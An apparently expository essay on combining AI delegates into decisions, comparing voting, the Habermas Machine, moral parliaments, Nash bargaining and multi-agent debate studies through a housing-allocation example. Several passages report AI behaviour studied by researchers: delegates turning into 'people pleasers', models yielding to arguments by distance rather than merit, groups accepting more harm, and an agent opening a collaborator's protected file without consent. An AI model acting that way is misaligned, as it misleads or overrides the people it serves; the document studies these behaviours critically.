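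Neither method is more accurate in every case. Suppose both premises have right answers and each delegate independently gets each one right 70 per cent of the time. When the family did refuse a suitable flat after fair warning, voting on premises gives the right verdict 61 per cent of the time and voting on the conclusion 49 per cent. When only one premise is true, voting on premises is right 83 per cent of the time and voting on the conclusion 89 per cent. The charity should therefore prefer to vote on the conclusion if penalising a family wrongly would be worse than letting a refusal go unpunished. Delegates that share a language model will probably make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the benefit of polling several under either method.

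Voting on premises also requires the delegates to agree on what follows from them. This requirement is reasonable when the charity has a published rule, but much less so when the panel is choosing among A, B and C. The caseworkers and the tenants' association could agree that one household is in urgent need and another has waited longer, and still disagree about who should get the flat.

### Voting on a statement

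A panel can also vote on wording. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tests a system that does this, the Habermas Machine. It uses two adapted versions of the 2022 model Chinchilla to look for a statement that a group of people would endorse.

As in the consensus procedure that Jarrett and colleagues studied, people write private opinions and later critiques without talking to one another. Groups typically have five members. One model drafts many candidate group statements, for example 32. A personal preference model then predicts how much each participant would agree with each draft, and the system turns these predictions into a ranking for each person. The preference model acts as a delegate that only ranks statements. According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, an essay about the system, adding up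 predicted strengths of agreement would require the questionable assumption that they are comparable between people. It could also reward people who exaggerate.

As an example of how to combine the rankings, the essay gives the Schulze rule, which extends pairwise majority to cases with cycles. It ranks two options by comparing the strongest chain of majority victories in each direction, where a chain is as strong as its weakest victory. In the housing cycle, C beats B directly with four votes. The only chain from B to C goes through A, and its weakest victory has three votes, so C ranks above B. A ties with both, which leaves A and C tied for first. An option that beats all the others, as B does in the original case, wins. Like the Borda count, the Schulze rule gives up independence, but it stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

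The participants then rank the leading drafts themselves, and the same rule determines the winner. After they give critiques, the system drafts and ranks revised statements, and the participants vote again.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one experiment with 439 participants, a randomly chosen member of each group acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. These mediators had some training but weren't professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

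In the three main experiments, the 1,692 participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 per cent of the time. To check that people didn't just like whatever came last, the researchers ran another experiment in which some of the later statements ignored the critiques. Groups gave higher rankings to the statements that used the critiques.

The researchers also found that the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of an issue grew by about eight points on average. In the first experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their groups didn't converge. In an analysis of the text, minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, which matched their share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised statements. People's own views still moved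 towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to be representative of the UK population, gave similar results in 2023. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, while views on Brexit didn't change.

Flechtner objects that a highly ranked statement doesn't show that people have reached common ground by reasoning. The model may have found wording that everyone could accept. On the housing panel, all five delegates might endorse a statement that need and waiting time both matter and that the charity should explain its decisions. They would still disagree about A, B and C. Flechtner calls the Habermas Machine's result "underdetermined" and suggests measuring whether participants came to share an understanding of how their concerns bear on the policies.

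Wording alone is unlikely to explain the results, because people's positions on the issues changed, and they moved further towards the rest of the group when they endorsed the final statement more strongly. Tessler and colleagues also claim less than Flechtner's standard requires, since they allow that people may endorse a statement as a fair record of continuing disagreement. Such a statement can still inform a later proposal. Flechtner's experiments used groups of language models, so they don't show that the people in this study failed to reason.

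This reply answers the objection that the agreement was only verbal, but people can converge on a position for unrelated reasons, and Tessler and colleagues didn't measure whether participants shared any reasons. The reply also doesn't apply to a panel made up entirely of AI delegates. If the housing panel's five delegates endorse a statement, no family or caseworker has read it, so nobody's view has changed.

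## Combining delegates by bargaining

Voting takes the delegates' positions as given, while bargaining lets delegates compromise. A delegate can give up a low priority in return for a higher one, or accept its second choice if another delegate does the same. Philosophers proposed the best-known design of this kind as a way for one undecided person to reach a decision.

### The moral parliament

*Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom, 2009) proposed the moral parliament, an imaginary assembly in which each ethical theory has delegates in proportion to a person's credence in it. The delegates bargain for one another's support and then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Someone with 90 per cent credence in egoism and 10 per cent in utilitarianism would live mostly selfishly, but might donate part of their income to research on existential risks because the utilitarian delegates would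 give up influence on other issues in exchange.

Under ordinary majority rule, the egoists in this example would never need to bargain. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if an option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, call this rule proportional chances voting and prefer it. Ten delegates out of a hundred can now give an option a 10% chance of winning, so the other ninety have a reason to offer them something. Delegates can trade a vote on one issue for a vote on another, propose new options, or agree to support a compromise.

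The delegates believe that a random draw will decide the outcome, but the parliament takes the option with the most votes, so the person never has to act on an option that almost nobody supports. Newberry and Ord admit that members of a real parliament would realize this. A designer can tell language-model delegates that the draw is real, although the models' training data may include descriptions of the trick. The trick is also harder to defend on a stakeholder panel, because the charity would have to mislead the tenants' delegate about how the decision is made.

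Newberry and Ord apply the method to Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Her parliament has 40 delegates for a utilitarianism that counts only human welfare, 30 for one that also counts pigs but not clams, 10 for one that counts all animals, and 20 for a ban on eating pork. Kira would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on curry, since none of them strongly objects to it, but they concede that the example is too loosely specified for a formal verdict. Linguine seems at least as likely, because the first 70 delegates prefer it to curry, the pork ban allows it, and only the 10 who count all animals have a reason to oppose it.

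### The flats, with a draw as the fallback

We can calculate a definite answer in the housing case because it has scores. Suppose that if the five delegates can't agree, the charity picks one of their first choices at random. This draw is between the three policies, whereas option B is a lottery among households. A and C have two supporters each and B has one, so the chances are 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.4 for C. The caseworkers' delegate scores A at 10, B at 6 and C at 0, so its expected score from the draw is 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.4 × 0 = 5.2.

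| Delegate | Expected score from the draw | Score for B | Gain from agreeing on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 5.2 | 6 | 0.8 |
| Health service | 5.6 | 6 | 0.4 |
| Families long on the list | 5.4 | 7 | 1.6 |
| Tenants' association | 5.6 | 6 | 0.4 |
| Housing office | 4.4 | 10 | 5.6 |

Every delegate does better under option B than under the draw. Option A would leave the families, the tenants' association and the housing office worse off than the draw would, and option C would leave the caseworkers, the health service and the housing office worse off.

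The software has to make the agreement binding, because otherwise each side has a reason to break its promise. If the caseworkers' delegate alone switched its vote from A to B, its expected score would fall from 5.2 to 4.4. If the families' delegate also switched, from C to B, the caseworkers' expected score would be 5.6 and the families' 6.2. But the caseworkers' delegate could then raise its expected score to 6.4 by going back to A.

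A small change in the scores could also prevent a deal. If the health service scored B at 5 instead of 6, the draw would be worth 5.4 to it, and its delegate would refuse.

### The Nash bargaining solution

B is the only option here that all five delegates prefer to the fallback. When several options pass that test, the panel needs a way to choose among them. The mathematician John Nash proposed one in 1950. The Nash bargaining solution is the option x that maximises the product of the delegates' gains over the fallback,

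∏ᵢ (uᵢ(x) − dᵢ),

where uᵢ(x) is delegate i's score for the option and dᵢ is its score for the fallback. Options that leave any delegate worse off than the fallback don't qualify.

Suppose that without an agreement the charity allocates no flats, and every delegate scores that outcome 0. The product for B is 6 × 6 × 7 × 6 × 10, or 15,120. The products for A and C are 0, because the families give A a 0 and the caseworkers give C a 0. B would still win if both of those scores were 1, since A's product would be 400 and C's would be 200. If the fallback is the draw instead, B's product is about 1.15, and A and C don't qualify.

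Multiplying gains favours options that share them evenly. Gains of 4 and 4 have a product of 16, while gains of 2 and 6 have a product of 12, although both pairs add up to 8. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, list the four conditions that only Nash's solution satisfies:

- Scale invariance: stretching or shifting one delegate's scale doesn't change the result.
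- Pareto optimality: no available option is better for one delegate and at least as good for all the others.
- Symmetry: if all the delegates have the same scores and the same fallback, they all do equally well.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing an option that would not have won doesn't change the result.

Nash's proof assumes that the panel can also agree to choose between options at random, with any probabilities. If the housing panel can do this, B is still the solution for both fallbacks.

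Scale invariance removes the problem with summed scores. C won the sum when the families' delegate multiplied its scores by 100, but the same change multiplies every product by 100, so B still wins. Like normalising, though, the method ignores real differences in how much the delegates care.

The independence condition holds only while the fallback stays the same. If the fallback is a draw among the delegates' first choices, removing an option can change the draw, and a delegate that expects less from the draw will accept less from a deal.

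### Formalising the parliament

Newberry and Ord argue that a parliament can find compromises that maximising expected choiceworthiness misses. Suppose two theories have equal credence. One option scores 10 on the first theory and 1 on the second, another scores 1 and 10, and a compromise scores 5 on both. Expected choiceworthiness is 5.5 for either extreme and 5 for the compromise. If the panel has to pick one option outright, the Nash solution with a fallback of zero selects the compromise, because the product of its scores is 25, compared with 10 for either extreme. But under proportional chances voting, delegates who care about expected scores would reject the compromise, because each would expect 5.5 from a random draw between the extremes.

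Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) examine the idea more formally in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*. They leave out voting and use a weighted Nash solution, which raises each theory's gain to the power of the person's credence in it. Splitting a theory into two identical copies that share its credence therefore doesn't change the result. They point out that theories don't literally bargain, so no fact determines what would happen if they failed to agree. This fallback could be the worst available outcome for each theory, a draw weighted by credence, or doing nothing.

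When only two options exist and the theories disagree about them, the delegates have nothing to trade. With either of the first two fallbacks, the Nash solution is then the weighted draw. In *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves gives the example of someone with 90 per cent credence that eating meat is permissible and slightly preferable, and 10 per cent that it is seriously wrong. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would probably require them to refrain. The Nash solution requires them to eat meat with a probability of 90 per cent, however wrong it is on the second theory.

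Stakes begin to matter when the delegates can bargain over several decisions together. In another of Greaves's examples, a person with equal credence in utilitarianism and common-sense morality must decide both whether to kill one person or let two die and whether to give money to reducing extinction risk or to local people in need.

| Plan | Utilitarian score | Common-sense score |
|---|---|---|
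| Kill one, fund work on extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund work on extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help local people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help local people | −10 | 10 |

A draw between the two theories' favourite plans has an expected score of 0 under each theory. The second plan scores 9 under each, so the delegates agree on it, and each delegate gets its way on the decision that matters more under its theory. If the person takes the two decisions separately, a 50–50 draw settles each one, and the expected score under both theories is 0 again.

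The result of bargaining depends on how many decisions the model puts together, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the problem of small worlds. They consider any choice short of a whole lifetime's decisions arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the model should include whatever plans the person can decide on now. That seems a workable rule for a panel too. The families' delegate might accept giving flats to those in greatest need first if the caseworkers' delegate agreed to drop the penalty for refusing a flat. A charity that convened a new panel for each question would rule out this trade.

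Greaves also raises a problem with theories that value all outcomes equally. Such a theory never gains from an agreement, so its factor is always zero, which makes the product zero for every option. If the housing panel's fallback were the draw, a donors' delegate with no preference about the flats would reduce every option's product to zero. The designer could leave out indifferent delegates, but a delegate with a tiny preference would still count in full.

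In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. In the published paper of the same title (2024), they concluded that bargaining is neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

### Shares instead of chances

Kaczmarek and colleagues use a fallback that often involves no chance. Each theory's representative gets a share of the person's resources, in proportion to the person's credence in that theory, to spend as it likes or to trade. Someone with 60 per cent credence in a theory that favours deworming children, and 40 per cent in one that favours soup kitchens, would divide their donations 60–40. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would instead send everything to deworming if, on each theory, the favoured charity were five times as valuable per dollar as the other.

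The representatives depart from this split only when a trade benefits them all. In one of the paper's examples, a donor has equal credence in a theory that it is good to create happy people and a theory that creating people is wrong. Without a trade, one representative would fund a fertility programme and the other a contraception programme. The two programmes would cancel each other out, leaving both representatives with a score of 0. Each would score 3 if all the money went to malaria nets, so they agree to fund those instead.

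If the charity had five flats, each housing delegate could control one. Two flats would go to the households in greatest need, two to those who had waited longest, and one to a household chosen by lottery. If each delegate's score for this mixture is the average of its scores for the five flats, the totals are the same as for the draw, and all the delegates would again prefer B. But if they failed to agree, dividing the flats would have one advantage over the draw, because no side would risk losing every flat.

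Proportional shares are easier to justify for moral theories than for stakeholders. A person has credences in the theories before the bargaining starts, but the tenants' association has no prior claim to a fifth of the charity's flats. It would control that share only because somebody chose to have five delegates on the panel.

Some decisions can't be divided. In another of the paper's examples, ten giraffes are trapped in one flooding mineshaft and twenty canaries in another. Blocking one shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the others, and dividing the bricks between the shafts kills them all. Doing nothing saves six giraffes and twelve canaries. On one theory, a canary is worth as much as a giraffe, and on the other, a quarter as much. For cases like this, Kaczmarek and colleagues consider giving each theory a chance of deciding that matches its credence. With equal credences, this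 lottery has an expected value of 15 on the first theory and 7.5 on the second. Doing nothing is worth 18 (6 + 12) on the first and 9 (6 + 3) on the second, so their delegates agree to do nothing.

When no such agreement exists, the draw can have unpleasant results. A person with 10 per cent credence in a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a trolley would have a 10 per cent chance of pushing him. One of the paper's three authors finds this plausible, while another calls it "wildly unattractive". The paper offers an alternative that follows the most probable option, much like Newberry and Ord's trick.

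### The Automated Parliament

Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler (2023), in *Automated Parliaments*, designed a version in which AI delegates for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics would bargain. Each delegate consists of three models. The generator writes an answer to a moral question from the standpoint of the delegate's theory, the modifier rewrites the other delegates' answers, and the evaluator scores answers from 0 to 1 for how well they fit the theory. Every other delegate modifies each answer once, in turn. The evaluators then score the finished answers, and the program weights the scores by credence and chooses the answer with the highest total.

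In their example, twenty people are stranded on an island with little food. The deontologist proposes equal shares. The utilitarian changes this to shares based on the calories people say they need, and the virtue ethicist adds that nobody should lie about their needs.

The modifiers would learn by being rewarded for versions that fitted their own theories and scored highly with the other evaluators. A modifier would get a bonus for producing the round's best-scoring version, but only if its own evaluator rated that version above a threshold. Without the threshold, a modifier could win the bonus by becoming a "people pleaser" and abandoning its theory.

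Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the evaluators. They gave the 2023 versions of Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 example answers with human-chosen scores for each theory, then asked the models to score 20 more. The squared errors totalled 2.98 for Claude, 3.39 for Bard and 3.78 for ChatGPT. When the models saw no examples and gave each answer a single score for all three theories, the totals were 4.60, 12.23 and 10.6. Errors were on average 57 per cent lower with examples and separate scores for each theory.

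This comparison favours the new design, because a single score can't match three different human scores, and the baseline models had no examples to learn from. The human scores were also inconsistent. Two almost identical items say that people should keep a promise even if something more important comes up, but the human score for virtue ethics is 0.8 on one and 0.6 on the other. The new evaluators' typical error, 0.22 to 0.25, is not much larger than this difference of 0.2.

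The experiment therefore doesn't show whether language models can reach good compromises by rewriting one another's answers. Its last step also adds up scores across theories, although Newberry and Ord proposed their parliament partly to avoid comparing theories in that way.

### When to simulate a negotiation

Bargaining among several models takes computing time, and most decisions don't need it. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose a way for an AI system to choose how much effort to spend. They start from contractualism, the view that the right action depends on what the affected parties would agree to under suitable conditions. The system usually can't work out that agreement exactly, so it chooses among approximations. It can bring real people together, simulate a negotiation between them, ask what would happen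 if everyone followed a certain rule, or apply a rule that stands in for an earlier agreement.

A rule is the better choice when the case is ordinary and the stakes are low, and a simulated negotiation when the case is unusual or a mistake would be costly. Formally, the system chooses the method m that maximises

E[∏ᵢ Δuᵢ(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ)],

where xₘ is the arrangement the method leads to, Δuᵢ is party i's gain from it, and C is the cost of using the method. On the housing panel, "longest wait first" might serve as the rule for most flats. If the next vacancy were the only wheelchair-accessible flat and the first household in line didn't need it, the system would stop and simulate what the households would agree to.

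The formula loses one of the Nash solution's advantages, which is that its outcome doesn't depend on the scale of each party's scores. Multiplying one party's scores by 100 multiplies the product by 100 but leaves the cost unchanged, so the choice of scale can determine whether a negotiation seems worth its cost.

Levine and colleagues tested the idea by prompting four language models on 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file on a shared drive when the research collaborator who owns it can't be reached. In the 120 easy cases, following the rule and negotiating lead to the same answer. In the 120 hard cases, breaking the rule would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects.

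One prompt told the models to apply rules, another to simulate a negotiation, and a third to decide first which method suited the case, while a minimal prompt only asked for a judgment. Rule-following produced short answers that were accurate on easy cases but often wrong on hard ones. Simulated negotiation was almost always right but produced the most text. Choosing a method first fell in between. It was highly accurate on easy cases and led the models to negotiate more often on hard ones. This approach helped o4-mini, the smallest of the four models, the most.

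The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves and used the contractualist solution as the standard, so a prompt that tells a model to look for that solution should do well. This makes the accuracy figures less impressive. The results still show that the models could follow each method and that rules failed where the researchers expected them to. In each test, a single model imagined all the parties, so the study doesn't show that separate delegates would negotiate any better.

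### What people regard as the best compromise

Levine and colleagues treat the Nash product as one way to measure the ideal agreement. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested whether people's judgments fit this measure. They asked adults in the United States to imagine three equally large groups and choose the "best compromise" among three health proposals. For example, one proposal might cut the average cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the others, while another cuts it by $51 for all three. The first has the larger sum of benefits (203 to 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 to 10,201).

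In one set of scenarios where the Nash option differed from the option with the largest sum, people who saw only the numbers chose the Nash option in 116 of 216 answers and the largest sum in 37. With a bar chart designed to make the sums easy to compare, the Nash option's lead widened to 165 to 26. People also preferred the Nash option to the one that was best for the worst-off group. When the researchers subtracted a penalty for inequality from the sum, people still favoured the Nash option wherever the two methods disagreed.

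The wording of the question may have encouraged this, since "compromise" suggests that every group should get something. People might answer differently if asked which proposal the health department should adopt. Participants without charts also found the task hard. When the sum and the product favoured the same proposal, they chose it 56 times out of 132, compared with the 44 expected from guessing.

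The main language model in the study, a 2023 version of GPT-4, favoured the Nash option even more strongly than people did. But in the same set of scenarios, when both methods selected the same proposal, GPT-4 did better than chance in only one of four conditions. Claude 3 behaved similarly, and the smaller models were closer to guessing. GPT-4 may therefore have chosen the Nash option for some other reason, such as a preference for equal numbers.

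The choice of method would not affect most decisions. Moore and colleagues applied both methods to existing collections of moral judgments and found that the methods disagreed in 15 per cent of cases from Value Kaleidoscope but only 0.7 per cent from Moral Machine, a survey about self-driving cars. The methods also agree on the flats, where B has both the largest sum and the largest product.

### Whether a simulated agreement binds anyone

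If the housing delegates agree on B and the charity tells the long-waiting families that they would have accepted it, the families can answer that they didn't accept it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made this objection in 1973 to John Rawls, who had derived principles of justice from what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Dworkin argued that a hypothetical contract is not a contract, so it can't create the obligations that a real one does. Someone who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before finding out that it was valuable, isn't obliged to sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

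Contractualists can accept this and still use hypothetical agreement to test whether a decision is justifiable to each person it affects. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Levine and colleagues mention this as an alternative to their own standard of mutual benefit. On this view, the charity should give the families its reasons rather than claim that they consented. Those reasons might be that B offers every household a chance and that each alternative would leave some other party with almost nothing. The families can then dispute them, which they couldn't do if their delegate's agreement had already settled the matter.

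This is a good reply to Dworkin, but it fits Nash bargaining poorly, because a Nash bargain depends on how well each party would do without a deal. If two parties are dividing 100 points and would otherwise get nothing, each receives 50. If one of them would have 40 points anyway, it receives 70 and the other receives 30. Similarly, a household that can wait would get better terms than one sleeping in a car, and the second household could reasonably reject that. The bargain therefore cannot justify an outcome unless what each party would have without a deal is justified first.

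Real consent still differs from simulated consent. Levine and colleagues describe a town that bans noise after 10 p.m., where all the neighbours have agreed to a late New Year's Eve party. Because they have waived their objection, making an exception wrongs none of them. The collaborator whose protected file an AI agent opens has not agreed to anything. The agent may have had good reasons to expect permission, but if the collaborator objects afterwards, it can only point to those reasons.

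## What discussion does to the judgment

When delegates bargain, they change what they will accept but keep their own views of what would be best. Discussion can also change those views. Political theorists use the word "deliberation" for discussion in which people exchange reasons about a matter of common concern and weigh them before deciding what to do.

Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, look for a shared understanding of which considerations matter and how they bear on the options. They don't treat consensus as the aim of deliberation. Two people who disagree about nuclear power can share this understanding if both know that they disagree because one worries more about its risks and the other about climate change. People can also agree without sharing an understanding. The caseworkers and the tenants' association might both vote for the lottery because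 each mistakenly believes it favours their own side.

A change of opinion doesn't show that people deliberated well. Niemeyer and colleagues point out that groups can drive their members to more extreme positions without anyone weighing reasons.

### What discussion should add to a vote

Unlike a vote, a discussion can bring out a reason that only one delegate had, expose a mistake, or produce an option nobody had proposed. If discussion does this, groups that talk before voting should do better than groups that only vote. Researchers can test this on questions with a right answer.

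Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, gave five copies of a small language model questions from seven tests, including arithmetic, medicine and formal logic. In one version, a vote selected the most common of the five first answers. In the others, the copies read one another's answers and revised their own for two, three or five rounds before the vote. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

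| Model | One agent | Best form of debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 62.0 | 69.9 | 72.4 |

Debate did better than voting alone on some of the tests, but it could also make the answers much less accurate. In arithmetic, the Qwen agents' vote was right 99 per cent of the time without debate and 67 per cent after five rounds in which every agent saw all the answers.

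Choi and colleagues explain the result with a mathematical model. Suppose an agent puts a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so that its belief in the right answer is 60 per cent. It then sees five answers, including its own, and adds 1 to the weight of an answer each time an agent gives it. If every agent has a 60 per cent chance of being right, it should expect three right answers and two wrong ones. Its weights become 9 and 6, which is still 60 per cent. A particular discussion may raise or lower the figure, but on average it stays the same. In symbols,

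E[pᵢ,ₜ | αₜ₋₁] = pᵢ,ₜ₋₁,

where pᵢ,ₜ is agent i's belief in the right answer after round t, and αₜ₋₁ stands for all the agents' weights after the previous round. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. The result requires that the agents whose answers i sees believe in the right answer, on average, as strongly as i does.

Voting, by contrast, magnifies a small advantage. If the right answer is slightly more likely than any other, a large enough group will almost always choose it.

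In the model, a proof and a bare assertion each add 1 to the weight, so its results don't rule out that good arguments help. The experiments are better evidence on whether they do, because the agents read one another's responses and their average accuracy hardly changed from round to round.

Debate helps when something favours the right answer. When Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning correct answers, Qwen's average rose to about 83 per cent. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) adds confidence scores to the same mathematical model and shows that debate then improves beliefs on average, provided confident agents are more often right. It also shows that starting with more varied answers raises the chance of success, although in that case the debate itself still adds nothing.

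### Why moral questions may be different

A designer can't use either remedy for a housing panel, because there are no known correct answers and no way to check whether confident delegates are right more often. Voting also loses its advantage, because when most copies of a model give the same moral verdict, the vote shows what that model tends to say, which may not be the best answer.

Delegates with conflicting viewpoints also break the condition that agents hold equally strong beliefs on average. Choi and colleagues extend the mathematics to mixed groups, using a measure for the whole group instead of each agent. When they tested agents with different professional roles, debate did slightly better than voting on medical questions (up to 84.2 per cent against 82.4) but worse on school mathematics (up to 89.0 against 93.7).

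The equations don't depend on whether the favoured answer is correct, so they would also predict that support for any moral option stays level on average during a discussion. If groups consistently drift in one direction on moral questions, the model doesn't describe those discussions.

*Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) provides some direct evidence that language models revise moral and factual answers differently. Wang and Koch asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to place themselves on a seven-point scale for 78 moral dilemmas. Each model then read an argument for another position. When that position was one or two points away, the models closed 30 to 50 per cent of the gap. When it was at least four points away, they closed 7 to 24 per cent. On 17 factual questions, distance had no significant effect on three of the four models tested. The factual test was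 small, but it is a reason not to assume that results from mathematics or medicine apply to moral questions.

If delegates behave the same way, a moderate objection will move them further than a radical one, regardless of which has better reasons behind it.

### Groups that accept more harm

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, found that models consistently made more utilitarian judgments in groups than alone. They gave six models standard dilemmas, such as whether to push one person to their death to save five. A lone model reflected on each dilemma and rated the moral acceptability of the harmful act from 1 to 7. In groups, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds, instructed to work towards a shared judgment. Each copy then reflected privately and gave a final rating.

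Groups rated the acts as more acceptable than lone models did. Across all the dilemmas, being in a group multiplied the odds of a higher rating (the chance of one divided by the chance of not getting one) by about 1.4, a log-odds estimate of 0.31. For "personal" dilemmas, where someone harms a victim directly, the odds rose by a factor of 1.8 (a log-odds estimate of 0.59). If a lone model had an even chance of rating such an act above the midpoint, a group member's chance would be about 64 per cent. Ratings did not change significantly for dilemmas with indirect harm, such as flipping a switch.

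| Model | Effect of being in a group (log-odds) | Odds of a higher rating multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.65 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.23 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.68 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4.1 (significant only in groups of three) | 0.57 | 1.8 |

Human groups shift in the same direction, but apparently for a different reason. Keshmirian and colleagues cite work by Rokosz, Białek and colleagues, who separated three influences on people's judgments: consequences, moral rules and a preference for doing nothing. People in groups became more sensitive to consequences, while their respect for rules didn't change.

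The six models resembled people on this test when averaged together, but not individually. The only acts GPT-4.1 groups became more willing to take were those that broke a moral rule and had the best consequences. Llama 3.3 groups also became more favourable to some decisions with the worst overall outcomes, which greater sensitivity to consequences can't explain.

The shift appeared in all six models, but the explanations for individual models are less well supported. Several depend on results only just below the usual threshold for significance, and the paper describes both a negative coefficient for QwQ and a positive one for GPT-4.1 as the same kind of increase.

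It is also unclear how much the agents influenced one another. Group members wrote for six rounds and had been told to seek agreement, and either the repeated writing or the instruction could have changed their ratings. No agent spoke for a stakeholder or a moral theory. A hospital panel with a Kantian delegate might not become more willing to take a ventilator from one patient to save others. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest that assigned starting positions could weaken or strengthen the effect.

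### Who gives way

When different models discuss a case together, some change their verdicts far more than others. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash assigned blame in 1,000 quarrels from an internet forum, chosen because they had divided its readers. The researchers told the models to change their verdicts if necessary, but not merely to reach agreement.

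In the first set of debates, two models gave their verdicts at the same time. If they disagreed, each read the other's explanation and answered again, for up to four rounds. The table shows the percentage of disagreements in which each model changed its first verdict.

| Pair | First model changed | Second model changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Claude | 3.1 | 28.2 |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 0.6 | 41.2 |
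| Claude and Gemini | 34.1 | 33.3 |

GPT-4.1 behaved very differently when the models took turns, so these figures don't show that it was simply stubborn. When Claude went first, GPT-4.1 saw Claude's verdict before giving its own, and the pair agreed in the first round almost 90 per cent of the time, compared with only 40 per cent when GPT-4.1 went first.

The researchers used a statistical model to separate an AI's tendency to repeat its own verdict from its tendency to follow its colleagues. GPT-4.1's odds of giving a verdict were multiplied by 8.3 if it had already given that verdict, and by 9.2 for each colleague who had just given it in the same round. The second figure was 5.2 for Gemini and 1.03 for Claude, so Claude hardly responded to verdicts from the same round.

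Whether GPT-4.1 agreed with Claude depended far more on when it read Claude's explanations than on the explanations themselves. In the simultaneous debates, GPT-4.1 read them after giving its own verdict and almost never changed it.

This is a problem for any panel that runs its delegates on different models. If GPT-4.1 spoke for the families and Gemini for the caseworkers, the families' position would probably survive a simultaneous discussion and the caseworkers' might not, for reasons unrelated to the flats. Collecting every delegate's position first would prevent early speakers from leading the others, but a delegate like GPT-4.1 would almost never change its position.

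When the researchers told the models to value consensus as much as correctness, all of them changed their verdicts more often, but they didn't agree more often. GPT-4.1 remained the least flexible. The researchers ran each debate only once, and they acknowledge that newer models, which reason before answering, may behave differently.

They also tested whether models that agreed on a verdict had come to share reasons for it. They had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identify up to five values in each explanation, such as personal autonomy or empathy. In debates that began with disagreement and ended in consensus, the overlap between the two models' lists grew by 30 to 60 per cent. That could mean that the models had come to reason about the quarrel in the same way, or that the one that changed its verdict had copied the other's justification. The lists can't distinguish these possibilities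 because they don't show how a value led to the verdict.

### A measure of shared understanding

Kreia Umbelino and Veri used the Deliberative Reason Index to check whether those who agree about the considerations also agree about the policies. In full, its formula is

DRI = 1 − (2/nₚ) Σ |ρ(Cᵢ, Cⱼ) − ρ(Pᵢ, Pⱼ)|.

Here Cᵢ is participant i's ratings of the considerations and Pᵢ is their ranking of the policies. The rank correlation ρ runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The sum covers all nₚ pairs of participants.

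For a small example, take the housing office and one long-waiting family. The office ranks the policies B, A, C and the family ranks them C, B, A, which gives a correlation of −0.5. Both also put four considerations in order, from most to least important:

- Housing office: a simple rule, a chance for everyone, urgent need, years of waiting.
- Family: a simple rule, years of waiting, urgent need, a chance for everyone.

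The correlation between these lists is 0.2, which differs from −0.5 by 0.7. With only one pair, the index is 1 − 2 × 0.7, or −0.4. The two disagree about the flats more than you would expect from their stated concerns.

Suppose the family now gives in and adopts the office's ranking of the policies without changing its concerns. The two rankings now match, so their correlation is 1, but the gap grows to 0.8 and the index falls to −0.6.

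Suppose instead that the family keeps its ranking but realises during the discussion that it values a simple rule mainly because such a rule protects people who have waited, so it moves years of waiting to the top of its list. The correlation between the considerations falls to −0.4, the gap shrinks to 0.1 and the index rises to 0.8. They still disagree about the flats, but the disagreement now matches their reasons.

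The example also shows a weakness in the index, which would have risen by the same amount if the family had rearranged its concerns merely to justify the policy it already wanted. Flechtner accepts that the index measures the effects good reasoning should have, which a group could produce without reasoning well.

### Results from 1,980 runs

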